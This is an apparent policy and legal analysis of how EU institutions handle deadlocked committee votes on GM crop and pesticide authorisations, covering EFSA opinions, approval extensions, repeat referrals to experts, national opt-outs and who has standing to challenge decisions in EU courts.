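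Abstentions make a deadlock more likely because both thresholds for a qualified majority apply to all member states, including those that abstain, which makes it harder for either side to reach one. This effect was clear in a March 2017 vote on renewing the licence for MON 810, an insect-resistant maize grown in Spain. FeedNavigator's *Vote against GM crops for cultivation in Europe* (2017) gives figures from the organic farming group IFOAM-EU. Eight states with 34.45% of the population voted for renewal, and six with 22.26%, including Germany and Belgium, abstained. The other 14, with the remaining 43.29%, voted against.

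If all six abstaining states had voted against, the opponents would have had 20 states and 65.55% of the population, just enough to block the renewal. If they had all voted in favour, the supporters would still have fallen short, with 14 states and 56.71%. By abstaining, the six governments avoided taking a side in public, but they prevented a rejection and left the decision to the Commission.

The committees can settle a controversial case. In late 2017 the appeal committee voted to renew the approval of the weedkiller glyphosate for five years. Three governments had abstained in the standing committee because they wanted a longer approval, then accepted five years as a compromise. According to the European Commission (2017), 18 states representing 65.71% of the population voted in favour and nine voted against. With so narrow a majority, one medium-sized state could have caused another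 deadlock by abstaining.

### The renewal of maize NK603

NK603, a maize developed to tolerate glyphosate, shows how the procedure works today. The EU authorised it in 2015 for import but not for cultivation, and Bayer applied for a renewal on 11 March 2024. EFSA published a favourable opinion on 20 June 2025, having found nothing in the application to change its 2009 conclusions. A public consultation on the opinion produced no comments, according to the European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution*, sent to Parliament in April 2026.

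The standing committee reached no opinion on 14 October 2025, and the appeal committee reached none on 28 November. On 16 December Parliament objected by 479 votes to 173, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Resolution on the draft Commission Implementing Decision*.

Parliament has no vote on such decisions. Under Article 11 of the comitology regulation, it can only tell the Commission that a draft goes beyond the powers the legislators gave it. The Commission must then review the draft and tell Parliament whether it will keep, change or withdraw it.

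The European Parliament's *Genetically modified maize NK603* (2025) claims that the Commission exceeded its powers, but most of the text concerns other matters. It criticises EFSA's assessments for including no long-term toxicity studies and no detailed analysis of how the maize might interact with pesticide residues. It also notes that EFSA considers several broader environmental and socio-economic effects to be outside its remit. It objects to any authorisation without the support of a qualified majority of governments, calling this a "persistent democratic deficit".

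The Commission renewed the authorisation on 27 February 2026. In its April reply, it wrote that it had followed every step the legislators had laid down and that the decision was its own to take. Because Parliament may object only that the Commission has exceeded its powers, the Commission considered itself "not required to justify the implementing act" on the other points. It meant that it owed Parliament no justification, but Article 296 still required it to state reasons in the decision itself.

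The Commission nevertheless answered most of Parliament's points, and some of the answers are good. Parliament had objected to importing crops that tolerate herbicides banned in the EU, such as glufosinate. The Commission pointed out that NK603 tolerates glyphosate, which is not banned. Parliament had correctly named glyphosate elsewhere in the same resolution, so it's likely that Parliament, which has no legal duty to give reasons, carelessly reused a passage from an objection to another crop.

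The Commission's other answers are weaker. When Parliament complained about effects that EFSA had not examined, the Commission replied that EFSA had covered all relevant aspects of safety "within the remit of EFSA's responsibilities". But some of those effects were outside EFSA's remit, so a favourable opinion could not settle concerns about them. On pesticide residues, the Commission contradicted Parliament by maintaining that EFSA had considered possible combined effects of the herbicides. A court could have checked both claims against EFSA's opinion, but nobody has that task when the institutions only exchange letters after the decision.

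### How often the committees deadlock

Committee deadlock is the norm for GM food and feed. In its 2017 proposal to change the voting rules, the European Commission reported that there had "never been a qualified majority" for or against its draft GM authorisations. The appeal committee, which legislators created to help with difficult cases, had always reached the same result as the standing committee. For product authorisations in general, by contrast, the European Parliament has described adoption without a qualified majority as very much the exception.

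The best later count is in *Thirty six objections and counting* (2019), published by Greens/EFA, which opposed the authorisations. It reports that Parliament objected to 36 draft GM authorisations between December 2015 and May 2019. Governments had reached no opinion on 34 of them and had not yet held the final vote on the other two. By then the Commission had authorised 24 of the 36, and the Greens expected nine more authorisations within weeks.

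Parliament has kept objecting since, adopting 38 more objections in its 2019–2024 term, according to the European Parliament's *Genetically modified soybean MON 87705* (2026). For the current term, Votemap's *Objection to the renewal of the authorisation for GM soya MON 87769*, from an automated tracker of Parliament's votes, counts 31 by 21 October 2026. That makes 105 since 2015. All 31 passed, with 373 to 496 votes in favour. A majority of the centre-right European People's Party, Parliament's largest group, opposed every one, while the Socialists, the Greens, the Left and the far-right groups mostly voted in favour.

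Many of Parliament's objections come too late to affect the decision. Governments reached no opinion on the soybean MON 87705 on 27 April and 2 June 2026, and the Commission renewed its authorisation on 29 June. Parliament objected on 8 July by 466 votes to 175, with 16 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. The resolution lists Parliament's 24 earlier objections of the term. At least nine of these 25 objections concerned decisions the Commission had already adopted.

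The most recent deadlock was over MON 87769, a soybean with an altered mix of fatty acids. Governments reached no opinion on 9 September or on 20 October 2026, and Parliament objected the next day by 442 votes to 196. According to Votemap, Parliament argued, among other things, that earlier assumptions about how much people would consume could not be checked, since by the company's account nobody had imported the soybean or its oil into the EU during the whole authorisation period. Parliament's resolution does not bind the Commission, but if a company or government made a similar point in court, the judges would want to know how the Commission had dealt with it.

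### Why the duty to give reasons misses the governments

A committee vote is not a legal act, so Article 296 does not require a government to give reasons for voting against a genetically modified crop or abstaining. Under the comitology regulation, representatives can ask to have their position recorded in the minutes, but they do not have to explain it. The Commission official who chairs the committee, however, must explain how the discussion and any suggested amendments affected the draft.

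The published records give voters little help in finding out why their government opposed a product. In the glyphosate record, the European Commission referred to "one Member State" that wanted a study of effects on ecosystems and to three that had changed their position, but did not name them. Voters usually have to rely on what a minister chooses to tell them.

Governments sometimes put scientific arguments in writing. During EFSA's three-month consultation on the cotton GHB119, member states submitted many critical comments, according to the European Parliament, which saw major gaps in the comparison with ordinary cotton and in the toxicology. EFSA has to consider such comments, but nobody checks whether a government's later vote is related to them. A government could question the toxicology in the consultation and then vote against authorisation to protect its own maize growers, or vote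 against it without having sent EFSA any comments.

The Greens suspect that many governments like the arrangement. In 2019 they asked whether governments were happy to go on "hiding behind the big bad Commission", which they could blame at home. Suppose shoppers in an agriculture minister's country dislike GM food, but its pig farmers depend on imported GM soybeans. If the minister votes against a new soybean, shoppers are pleased, and the farmers still get their feed because the Commission authorises it. If a deadlock meant refusal, the minister would have to choose between the shoppers and the farmers. The voting record cannot show how many governments think this way, since a government that sincerely believed the soybean was dangerous would also vote against it.

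The Commission must give reasons for its authorisation, but because it follows EFSA, it can largely rely on the agency's opinion. If it refused the soybean, as the opposing governments want, it would have to explain to the standing committee why it departed from that opinion. It would also have to meet the *Pfizer* test if it disputed EFSA's scientific findings. These duties fall on the Commission, so the governments can oppose EFSA without legal consequences.

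If the opponents reached a qualified majority, the Commission could not adopt its authorisation, but it would still owe the company a decision. It would probably have to draft a refusal and find reasons for a choice that the governments had made. This would be easier if the governments had told the committee what they objected to, but they would not have to do so.

In *Pfizer*, by contrast, the deadlocked file went to the Council, whose ministers adopted the ban and so had to defend it in court. Under the 2011 rules, a deadlocked file goes to the appeal committee, where governments can oppose a product without having to defend the outcome.

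### The Amflora potato

In the Amflora potato case, judges annulled a GM authorisation that had followed a committee deadlock, without ruling on the science. BASF had modified the potato to contain more amylopectin, a starch useful to the paper industry. It also contained the antibiotic-resistance gene that Paskalev used to illustrate how scientific advice can hide a value judgment. BASF applied through Sweden for permission to grow the potato, and directly to the EU for permission to use it in animal feed and for accidental traces in food.

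According to the EU General Court's press release *The General Court has annulled the Commission's decisions* (2013), EFSA issued favourable opinions on a genetically modified potato in 2005. The committees of national representatives reached no opinion, so under the older rules the proposals went to the Council, which did not decide either. The Commission could then have authorised the potato, but it had learned of inconsistencies between EFSA's opinions and asked EFSA to explain them.

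In June 2009 EFSA confirmed in a consolidated opinion that Amflora posed no risk to health or the environment, although some of its experts dissented. The Commission did not send new drafts to the committees. On 2 March 2010 it granted both authorisations, citing the new opinion. Hungary sued, with France, Luxembourg, Austria and Poland in support, arguing that the potato was dangerous.

The General Court annulled both decisions on 13 December 2013. As Ehnert points out in *From Procrastination to Procedural Perfectionism* (2017), the court based its judgment on a procedural breach that it had raised of its own motion, not on Hungary's criticism of EFSA's science. The Commission had kept the substance of its original draft decisions but changed their scientific justification. The judges held that adding reasons based on a new EFSA opinion altered the drafts substantially, so the Commission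 should have let the committees see the opinion, including the dissents, and vote again.

A procedural mistake of this kind leads to annulment if the outcome could have been substantially different without it. The judges thought it could have been, because the earlier votes had been very divided and EFSA now expressed more uncertainty. A government that had relied on EFSA's earlier opinions might have changed its vote after reading the dissents. Another "no opinion" was more likely, given how consistently governments have deadlocked over GM crops, but the judges only had to find that a different result was possible.

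The judgment gives governments a right to see the Commission's final reasons before they vote, even though they do not have to explain their votes. It also gives the Commission an incentive not to ask EFSA to explain an inconsistency, since each new opinion may require another round of votes. Another round is worthwhile if the science has changed. But the Commission would have avoided the breach for which it lost if it had ignored the inconsistencies and authorised the potato earlier.

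The annulment came too late to matter much to farmers or BASF. According to FoodNavigator's *EU court annuls Commission GM potato approval* (2013), the company had announced in January 2012 that it would stop selling Amflora in Europe because the market did not accept it.

### What changed in 2011

The 2011 reform replaced the Council with the appeal committee. It also let the Commission choose whether to adopt its proposal after a final deadlock, whereas the old rules had required it to do so. The legal scholar Maria Weimer expected the reform to depoliticise GM authorisations. In one sense it could have, since ministers no longer had to vote on individual crops in the Council.

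The voting record suggests little changed under the new rules. The Council had routinely failed to decide on GM crops, and the appeal committee has done the same. Under the old rules, the Commission had to authorise crops after a deadlock, and it has continued to authorise them now that it has a choice. Opposition has also become more visible in Parliament, where members began a long series of objections in December 2015.

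The Commission's decisions since 2011 help show whether the old rules were the reason it authorised crops after a deadlock. Those rules required it to do so. It has since been free to refuse but never has, so either it agrees with EFSA every time or something else stops it.

### Whether the Commission could refuse

The Commission presents its decisions as the intended result of a system in which EFSA assesses the crop, governments have two opportunities to reject it, and the legislation leaves the final decision to the Commission. In the NK603 reply, the Commission added that its decision was consistent with the precautionary principle because EFSA had reached a positive conclusion after considering the governments' comments.

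In July 2014 Jean-Claude Juncker, who was about to become Commission President, told Parliament that he did not want the Commission to be able to decide on GM crops unless a majority of governments encouraged it to. The Commission later proposed changing the voting rules, but withdrew the proposal in 2025 because Parliament and the Council had not adopted it.

In *Commission's GM Review and Reform Proposal* (2015), Paskalev accuses the Commission of abdicating its responsibility. In its April 2015 review of GM legislation, the Commission had insisted that it was legally obliged to follow EFSA. Paskalev notes that, by then, it had never departed from EFSA's opinion on a GM crop.

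He first assumes that the Commission was right about its obligation and derives a contradiction. In its 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the Court of Justice held that EU institutions may not give broad discretion to bodies that the Treaties did not create, unless strict criteria and effective supervision limit its use. EFSA is such a body, so its role is lawful only if a political institution makes the final choice. But on the usual strict reading of *Pfizer*, the Commission needs scientific evidence of equal standing to depart from EFSA's opinion. EFSA's task is to gather all the relevant evidence, which leaves the Commission with nothing new to cite. The Commission must then always agree with EFSA, which in effect makes EFSA the decision-maker. The committees could have provided the missing supervision, but they are deadlocked.

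The Court of Justice has since relaxed *Meroni* by allowing the EU's securities regulator considerable discretion, including the power to bind outsiders. Paskalev answers that the legislators gave that regulator its powers openly and put national representatives on its board. EFSA's power over GM crops, by contrast, comes from committee deadlock and the Commission's refusal to use its own judgment.

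Paskalev then rejects his starting assumption. The judges in *Pfizer* reviewed the ban only for manifest error and upheld it, although the Council had relied largely on SCAN's own findings. An institution therefore does not always need fresh evidence. Paskalev also finds that none of the judgments the Commission cited in its review shows that refusing a GM application would be unlawful. Some concerned national restrictions on trade, which courts review more strictly than EU measures. In others, the judges found that the Commission had unlawfully delayed decisions on GM applications.

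Paskalev's better argument concerns the "other legitimate factors" in Article 7 of the legislation on GM food. His examples include the effects on traditional farming, the costs of keeping GM and conventional crops apart, and environmental policy. He says the Commission observed in its review that governments' objections were usually "not based on science but on other considerations", as if that disqualified them. The legislation allows such considerations, so the Commission could cite them in a draft refusal and explain why they outweigh the product's benefits.

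The Commission could have refused to authorise the cotton GHB119 while accepting EFSA's finding that the imported cotton was safe in Europe. Parliament argued that imports would encourage farmers elsewhere to grow more of the cotton and spray more glufosinate, which is classified as toxic to reproduction. If the Commission had based its refusal on that harm abroad, it would not have needed a rival study of the cotton's toxicity. It would still have needed evidence that European imports affect how much glufosinate farmers use in exporting countries.

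After *Amflora*, the Commission would almost certainly have had to send the committees a new draft, since one was required even when only the reasons for a decision changed. Governments might have deadlocked over the refusal too, but the Commission could then have adopted it after the appeal committee stage. The company would probably have sued, and the judges would have had to decide whether an EU decision on food and feed can legitimately consider harm to foreign farm workers and wildlife. The Commission could lose on that question.

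This legal risk partly explains why the Commission prefers to follow EFSA, but refusal remains possible. Paskalev is therefore right that the Commission has more choice than it admits. His charge of abdication is less convincing where the Commission has considered the other factors and decided they do not outweigh a favourable opinion. In the NK603 reply, it at least discussed international environmental commitments and competition from imports, although only after taking the decision.

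Following the opposing governments would not obviously be more democratic either. In the vote on MON 810, neither the opponents nor the supporters represented a majority of Europeans. The preamble's promise about a "predominant position" is little help, because the opponents were ahead but lacked that majority. Governments that abstained also helped create the deadlock, and they can then blame the Commission for it.

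Paskalev wanted the legislators to state clearly that the Commission may depart from EFSA's opinion, and to require it to consider the other legitimate factors and justify its choice. The Commission instead proposed in April 2015 to let national governments ban the use of authorised GM food and feed on their territory, much as the EU had allowed them to ban GM cultivation a few weeks earlier. Paskalev objected that this would leave the EU procedure unchanged and move the other factors to the national level.

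## Delay, repeat referral and other ways to avoid a reasoned decision

Governments that vote against a GM crop in committee leave the Commission to give the reasons. The Commission can also avoid giving them by leaving a file undecided, extending an old approval, sending an unwelcome opinion back to the experts, or letting national governments decide.

The effect of delay depends on whether the product is already on sale. A company with a new crop cannot sell it until the Commission decides, whereas a company with an old pesticide can usually keep selling it. An unfavourable opinion therefore does the pesticide company little harm if the Commission never makes the decision that should follow.

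### Maize 1507

In 2001 the American seed company Pioneer asked the EU to approve maize 1507, branded Herculex, for sale and cultivation. The plant produces a protein, Cry1F, that kills the larvae of certain moths, including the European corn borer. *The EU Adventures of ‘Herculex’* (Weimer and Pisani, 2014) follows the application over the next thirteen years.

EFSA gave a favourable opinion on Pioneer's maize in 2005, but the Commission sent no draft to the national representatives until Pioneer sued it in 2007. The representatives deadlocked in 2009. The rules then in force required the Commission to send its proposal to the Council, but it did not do so for about four years. Pioneer sued again, and in September 2013 the General Court held that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. In November the Commission sent the Council a proposal to authorise the maize.

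Nineteen governments opposed the proposal in February 2014, five supported it and four abstained, so the opponents fell short of a qualified majority. Twelve ministers then asked the Commission to withdraw it. The Commission should have authorised the maize under the old rules, but it did not. It put the crop to the governments' representatives again in 2017. They deadlocked again, and no authorisation followed.

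The Commission's record of always following EFSA on GM crops therefore covers only the decisions it has taken, most of them on imports. By delaying a decision on growing maize 1507, it in effect overrode EFSA towards caution, giving opponents what they wanted without rejecting EFSA's opinion or writing a recital that Pioneer could challenge. Delay would not help a company whose new product had received an unfavourable opinion, because the company needs a decision before it can sell the product.

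### What the law can do about inaction

The main legal remedy is an action for failure to act under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which Pioneer used. The applicant first calls on the institution to act. If the institution has not defined its position within two months, the applicant has another two months to sue. If the court agrees with the applicant, it declares the inaction unlawful, and the institution must take the measures needed to comply. But the court does not choose the outcome. Pioneer's victory obliged the Commission to send a proposal to the Council, but Pioneer still could not sell its seed to European farmers.

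A recent case about farm animals shows how complete an institution's answer must be. About 1.4 million people supported a citizens' initiative against keeping animals in cages, and in 2021 the Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023. Shortly before that deadline, the organisers asked for a new timeline. The Commission replied in February 2024 that it still intended to act but needed to continue its preparations. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European citizens' initiative 'End the Cage Age'* (2026), the General Court ruled on 25 November 2026 that this was a failure to act, because the Commission had to set a new timeline as long as it still intended to propose a ban.

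Under the ruling, a vague assurance that work is continuing does not satisfy a legal duty to give a date. However, the judges did not order the Commission to propose the ban. The Commission could presumably end the duty by announcing that it had abandoned the plan, but it can avoid that public admission by postponing the proposal. It can also still appeal. The ruling rests on a specific obligation in the law on citizens' initiatives, so it would not automatically apply to a late decision on a pesticide.

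Companies have also sought damages. In *CEVA*, two makers of veterinary medicines complained that the Commission had failed to act on a favourable scientific opinion about residues of the hormone progesterone. Hormones in meat were a highly contentious political issue at the time. In 2003 the Court of First Instance held the Commission liable for its inaction between January 2000 and July 2001. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2005, holding that the breach was not serious enough for damages given the scientific and political complexity of the file.

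After *CEVA*, an institution risks little financially by delaying in the disputes where it is most tempted to do so. A controversial product is nearly always politically complex, and the controversy may be the reason for the delay. One argument for the ruling is that the Commission might decide too quickly if it had to pay damages whenever it hesitated over conflicting evidence about a hormone.

The European Ombudsman can criticise delay but cannot force the Commission to end it. In January 2016 the Ombudsman closed an inquiry, prompted by industry associations, into late authorisations of GM food and feed, and found that the Commission's failure to meet its deadlines was maladministration. Those harmed by the delay were the companies waiting for authorisation.

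Delay can also harm opponents of an authorised product. In 2015 a German organisation asked the Commission to review its authorisation of a GM oilseed rape for import. The Commission had at most 18 weeks to answer and took about 35. It blamed the length of the request, its own workload and the need to consult EFSA twice. In a 2017 recommendation, the European Ombudsman said that the Commission had taken four months to reply after EFSA's last contribution, and that if the deadline was unrealistic, it should have proposed changing the law instead of extending the deadline for itself. Meanwhile, the authorisation remained in force and the organisation had no full answer to challenge in court.

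### Extending an old approval

Pesticide manufacturers can benefit from delay because the law lets an existing approval continue while the authorities reassess the substance. A first approval lasts up to ten years. Under Article 17 of the pesticide regulation, the Commission postpones the expiry date if, "for reasons beyond the control of the applicant", the approval is likely to run out before a decision on renewal. The manufacturer does not have to request the extension. The purpose is fair, since a company that supplied good data on time should not lose its market because a national authority is slow.

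The Commission came to use the rule routinely. It approved the fungicide boscalid from August 2008 until July 2018, and the manufacturer applied for renewal in 2015. In August 2019 EFSA asked for more information on 122 points. The Commission extended the approval by a year every year from 2018 to 2022, and then until April 2026. By that date boscalid would have been on the market for more than 17 years under an approval first granted for ten.

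Each extension was a legal act with recitals, so the duty to give reasons applied. But the Commission explained most of them with nearly the same sentence, saying that the assessment was late for reasons beyond the applicants' control. In 2022 it used that sentence for 50 substances at once. The Commission did not discuss whether boscalid was safe, and EFSA had not yet finished its conclusion, so there was nothing for the Commission to follow or override.

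Three environmental organisations asked the Commission to review such extensions and sued when it refused. Pollinis challenged the fifth extension for boscalid, PAN Europe challenged the sixth for another fungicide, dimoxystrobin, and the German foundation Aurelia Stiftung challenged the fourth for glyphosate. The General Court ruled for all three on 19 November 2025.

In the General Court's *Pollinis France v European Commission* (2025), the Commission argued that the law set no limit on how often it could extend an approval. It preferred several short extensions to one long one. The judges objected that if a court looked at each extension alone, the fifth would seem as harmless as the first, and nobody would examine the five years they added up to.

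The judges held that an extension is temporary and exceptional, and that the Commission may not grant it automatically. For each substance, the Commission must work out which steps of the procedure remain and allow exactly the time they need. It must also consider the total length of the procedure, because a substance may not stay on the market for a period that "greatly exceeds" that of its first approval. The judges did not specify a number of years. They said an identical, unexplained extension for 50 substances was difficult to reconcile with a duty to examine each case.

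The other main issue was who had caused the delay. The Commission considered it sufficient that another body, such as a national authority, had been late. Pollinis suspected that gaps in the manufacturer's data had contributed, but the Commission dismissed this as speculation. The General Court held that the Commission should have investigated. A manufacturer can meet every deadline and still delay the assessment by submitting poor data, and it does not have to intend the delay.

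In *Aurelia Stiftung v European Commission* (General Court, 2025), the Commission had a better explanation for the delay. The scientific literature on glyphosate was larger than for any other pesticide, the public consultation had produced much new information, and EFSA and ECHA had announced that they would be late. But the Commission had not examined what was missing from the manufacturers' dossier or how much delay the gaps had caused. Bayer Agriculture, which supported the Commission, objected that Aurelia had not shown that earlier documents would have sped up the procedure. The judges replied that Aurelia did not have to show this, because the Commission had applied the wrong legal test regardless of the facts.

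The boscalid and glyphosate judgments rest on this misreading of Article 17. The organisations had also complained of inadequate reasons, but the judges did not need to rule on that. In practice, the Commission will find it hard to show that it examined each substance unless it writes down what it found. The judgments therefore make the standard sentence about delay much riskier to use, but the judges did not address how far the Commission must explain its view of a substance's safety.

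### Extensions after the judgments

The General Court annulled the Commission's refusals to review the extensions, as the Court of Justice did a month later with cypermethrin, but it did not annul the extensions themselves. All three extensions had already ended. The Commission had refused to renew dimoxystrobin in 2023, extended boscalid again, and renewed glyphosate until December 2033.

The Commission had two months and ten days to appeal the glyphosate judgment. Aurelia Stiftung's *Glyphosat* (2026) describes the judgment as final and criticises the Commission for not carrying it out. In May 2026 the foundation formally called on the Commission to act. The Commission replied in July that the ten-year renewal had made a review of the one-year extension unnecessary. On 16 September Aurelia sued the Commission for failure to act.

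The Commission's position makes some practical sense, because no review can change what farmers sprayed in 2023. But the judges had already rejected a similar argument from Bayer because the Commission was likely to repeat its interpretation of the law. If a later approval always made an unlawful extension irrelevant, the Commission could escape the consequences of almost any judgment on extensions, since court cases usually last longer than the extensions. Challenges to the ten-year renewal itself are separate. Agir pour l'Environnement's *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026) reports that the French group was still waiting for a ruling on its challenge at the end of October.

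In its May 2026 letter to the Commission, PAN Europe complained that the Commission had proposed further extensions for many substances since the judgments. It conceded that the Commission now tried to justify each extension individually, but still considered the practice systematic. Individual justifications are at least part of what the General Court asked for, and they give opponents something specific to contest. The extensions of deltamethrin and chlorotoluron look harder to defend because, according to PAN Europe, earlier extensions had already more than doubled those substances' approval periods.

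A manufacturer confident of renewal gains little from a slow assessment, and a Commission lawyer reportedly told the General Court that industry had no interest in submitting incomplete dossiers. But one that expects a refusal earns money from every extra month the assessment takes. PAN Europe's *EU Court rulings should lead to better regulation of pesticides* blames the delays on poor dossiers and understaffed national authorities. It points out that governments could charge manufacturers higher fees to pay for more assessors.

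Extending an approval can delay the effect of adverse scientific findings, as happened with the herbicide S-metolachlor. The EU approved it in 2005 for ten years and kept extending the approval. According to *DUH-Klage gegen Pestizid-Genehmigungen vor EU-Gericht*, a statement by Deutsche Umwelthilfe, the German environmental group suing over the approval, ECHA classified the substance as a suspected carcinogen in June 2022. EFSA found that its breakdown products might exceed the legal limit in groundwater. The Commission nevertheless extended the approval in May 2023 until November 2024.

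The Commission did not use the whole extension. It banned S-metolachlor in January 2024, though German farmers could use up remaining products until July. The General Court noted in the boscalid case that an extension need not prevent an earlier ban. But the extension kept S-metolachlor on sale by default until the Commission banned it. Without it, the Commission could have kept the herbicide on sale only by openly renewing its approval against the evidence from both agencies.

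Decisions on pesticides have since slowed further. PAN Europe's *More delay in EU’s protection against hazardous pesticides* (2026) says that the committee meetings on pesticides had stalled for over a year, and that governments finally banned one hormone disruptor, buprofezin, in late September. It complains that flutolanil remains approved. The Official Journal of the European Union's *PAN Europe v Commission* (2026) records that the Commission had extended the approvals of flutolanil, dimoxystrobin and seven other substances in a single 2021 regulation.

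The legislators may also make extensions largely unnecessary. In December 2025 the Commission proposed, in its Food and Feed Safety Omnibus, to give most active substances approvals without an expiry date. The Commission would then need to take a decision to remove a substance but not to keep it, so it could ignore unfavourable evidence without writing even a standard sentence in a recital.

### Asking the experts again

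An institution that dislikes an opinion can also ask for another one. *Pfizer* allows this, and it is often responsible, since the first opinion may contain a mistake or new studies may have appeared. But the institution postpones its decision while the experts work, and may hope that they will change their minds.

In 2014 the EU authorised Translarna, a medicine for some patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, on condition that its maker supplied better evidence that it worked. Duchenne is an inherited disease that destroys the muscles, mostly in boys, and there are few treatments. In September 2023 the EMA's committee recommended against renewing the authorisation because later trials had not confirmed the benefit, and it upheld that recommendation in January 2024 after the company asked it to reconsider.

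Families and patient groups campaigned to keep the medicine. In May 2024 the Commission returned the opinion to the committee instead of adopting it, and asked for a review of all the evidence, including patient registry data. The committee reached the same conclusion in June and again in October. In March 2025 the Commission followed the committee's advice and ended the authorisation.

The referral gave patients access to Translarna for longer without requiring the Commission to explain why the committee was wrong. Such a delay is useful to a company facing an unfavourable opinion if its product is already on sale. The Commission could defend the referral by arguing that registry data can reveal effects that short trials miss, and that families deserved to know the committee had considered such data properly. The committee could also keep its view, which the Commission eventually accepted.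 If the Commission had wanted to renew the authorisation anyway, it would have had a duty to explain in detail why it departed from the committee's opinion.

Maize 1507 is better evidence that asking EFSA to look again can be worthwhile. Weimer and Pisani count six EFSA opinions on it. In 2005 EFSA concluded that growing the maize would not harm health or the environment. After several governments objected, the Commission asked EFSA to give more precise advice on managing the risks and to consult French scientists about monitoring other insects. EFSA replied that the monitoring plan was largely outside its remit. In 2008 the Commission sent it eleven independent studies, which EFSA said contained nothing new.

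In 2010 the Commission went back to EFSA with a critical report by Testbiotech, a German research group. EFSA again saw no reason to change its conclusion, but admitted that it needed better methods to estimate the danger to insects other than pests. It corrected itself in its next opinion. The concentration of Cry1F in maize 1507 pollen was about 350 times that of a similar insecticidal protein in MON 810 pollen. EFSA now acknowledged a possible risk to sensitive butterflies and moths if farmers took no precautions, and recommended measures to protect these insects.

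If the Commission had accepted EFSA's first opinion and authorised the maize, farmers might have planted it without the measures set out in the later opinions. EFSA still found the crop unlikely to harm the environment if farmers followed those measures, so the repeated questions improved the advice without reversing it. The Commission then made poor use of the improved advice. In its 2013 proposal to the Council, it wrote that there was no evidence of likely harm and left out nearly all the uncertainties that EFSA had admitted since 2005.

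The material an institution sends with a referral is one sign of whether the referral is sincere. The Commission sent studies and a detailed critique of maize 1507 to EFSA, which could examine and answer them. A bare request to reconsider gives the experts less to work on and suggests that the institution wants time or a different answer. The medicines regulation similarly provides for an opinion to go back to the agency if a government raises important scientific questions that the agency has not addressed. But EU law sets no general limit on the number of referrals. Someone who thinks the Commission is using them to stall would probably have to sue for failure to act, and the Commission could reply that it was still gathering evidence.

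### Letting national governments decide

The EU can also leave a decision to the member states. Directive 2015/412 allows governments to stop a GM crop from being grown on their territory even if EFSA considers it safe. A government can first ask the company, through the Commission and without giving a reason, to exclude all or part of its territory from the authorisation. If the company refuses, the government can impose a ban on grounds such as land use, agricultural policy or the economic effects on other farmers. The ban must be reasoned and proportionate, and the grounds may not conflict with EFSA's environmental risk assessment.

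When the directive took effect in 2015, seventeen countries and four regions of other countries asked for exclusions. The companies did not object, so the governments never had to justify a ban. Ministers could keep out crops that voters disliked without disputing EFSA's findings, and the companies avoided public fights over markets they had little hope of winning.

A good argument for this arrangement is that a ban meant to protect organic farmers in a region of small fields does not depend on whether maize pollen kills butterflies, so a government should not have to invent a scientific objection to justify it. The directive also lets countries with different kinds of farming reach different results. It was supposed to make EU decisions easier too, since a government that could ban a crop at home would have less need to block it elsewhere, but the deadlock over MON 810 in 2017 suggests that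 governments went on voting much as before.

The directive helps only opponents of a crop, because a government cannot use it to grow one that the EU has refused. A company whose pesticide receives an unfavourable opinion, however, may be able to get it onto a national market. In an emergency that farmers cannot contain by other reasonable means, a government may permit an unauthorised product for up to 120 days. PAN Europe reported in its May 2026 letter that Spain and Greece had used this power to allow abamectin in open fields, although the EU restricts it to enclosed spaces.

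In 2023 the Court of Justice limited these emergency permits. As PAN Europe reads the judgment, governments may not use them for products or uses that the EU has banned for health or environmental reasons. More than three years later, the Commission had not updated its guidance to governments. PAN Europe also found that EFSA's new instructions for assessing emergency permits still gave governments the option to permit a substance despite serious safety concerns.

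## Who can sue, how long it takes and what a win changes

Standing, the legal right to bring a case, largely determines which overrides a court can review. Pioneer could sue the Commission over maize 1507 because it had filed the application. The same court would probably have turned away a beekeeper who feared that a newly approved pesticide would kill her bees.

### Who has standing

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the member states, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission can bring an action for annulment against any binding EU act without showing that it affects them. Hungary used this right to challenge the authorisation of the Amflora potato, and the Parliament used it to challenge the authorisation of chromium trioxide.

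*Status of Natural or Legal Persons* (Kucko, 2017) sets out three narrower routes for companies, associations and individuals. They can challenge an act addressed to them, an act that concerns them directly and individually, or a "regulatory act" that concerns them directly and needs no implementing measures. The Lisbon Treaty added the third route in 2009. It covers general rules that are not legislation, such as the Commission's regulations on pesticides.

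An act concerns someone directly if it changes their legal position by itself and leaves no real choice to the authorities that carry it out. Individual concern is harder to show. The Court of Justice defined it in 1963, when Plaumann, a German importer of clementines, challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower the import duty. The Court held that applicants must have some quality or circumstance that sets them apart from everyone else, and that Plaumann did not because anyone could import clementines.

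This test has applied for more than 60 years, according to *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation*, and Peers and Costa write that legal scholars have widely criticised it for decades. One objection is that the more people an act harms in the same way, the less chance any of them has of challenging it.

### Why Pfizer qualified

The Court of First Instance held that Pfizer could challenge the ban on virginiamycin because it had filed an application three months before the ban was adopted. Being the world's only producer of the antibiotic was not enough, because the law allowed other companies to make it too.

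The EU was then changing its rules so that each authorisation of an antibiotic in feed would belong to a particular company. Only the company behind the original scientific file could apply for a new authorisation, and had to do so before 1 October 1998. Pfizer applied on 15 September. This gave it certain procedural rights, such as being told if the authorities rejected or postponed its application, and the law would have protected its data from competitors for ten years. The ban ended or at least suspended that procedure, and so affected Pfizer differently from anyone else. Pfizer could challenge the ban on virginiamycin, but not on the other three antibiotics in the same regulation.

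Denmark argued that the case belonged in the national courts, where Pfizer had also sued. If Pfizer had missed the October deadline, the judges might have agreed and never compared the Council's reasons with SCAN's opinion.

In *Armement coopératif artisanal vendéen (ACAV) and Others v Council* (2000), operators of fishing vessels challenged an EU ban on drift-nets for certain species. The Court of First Instance dismissed their case as inadmissible, even though they fished for one of those species and had a great deal to lose.

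Companies can now sue more easily because the third route often spares them from proving individual concern. The Court of Justice has also been generous about access to court in another field, data protection. In February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice upholds WhatsApp's appeal*, it annulled an order that had declared WhatsApp's action against a European Data Protection Board decision inadmissible.

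### The imbalance between companies and the public

A company that the Commission refuses a permit has a motive to sue, usually has the right to, and can afford to lose. According to the court's order in Times Higher Education, Pfizer had to pay both its own legal costs and the Council's when it lost, including those of its failed attempt to suspend the ban. The four trade associations that supported it also had to contribute.

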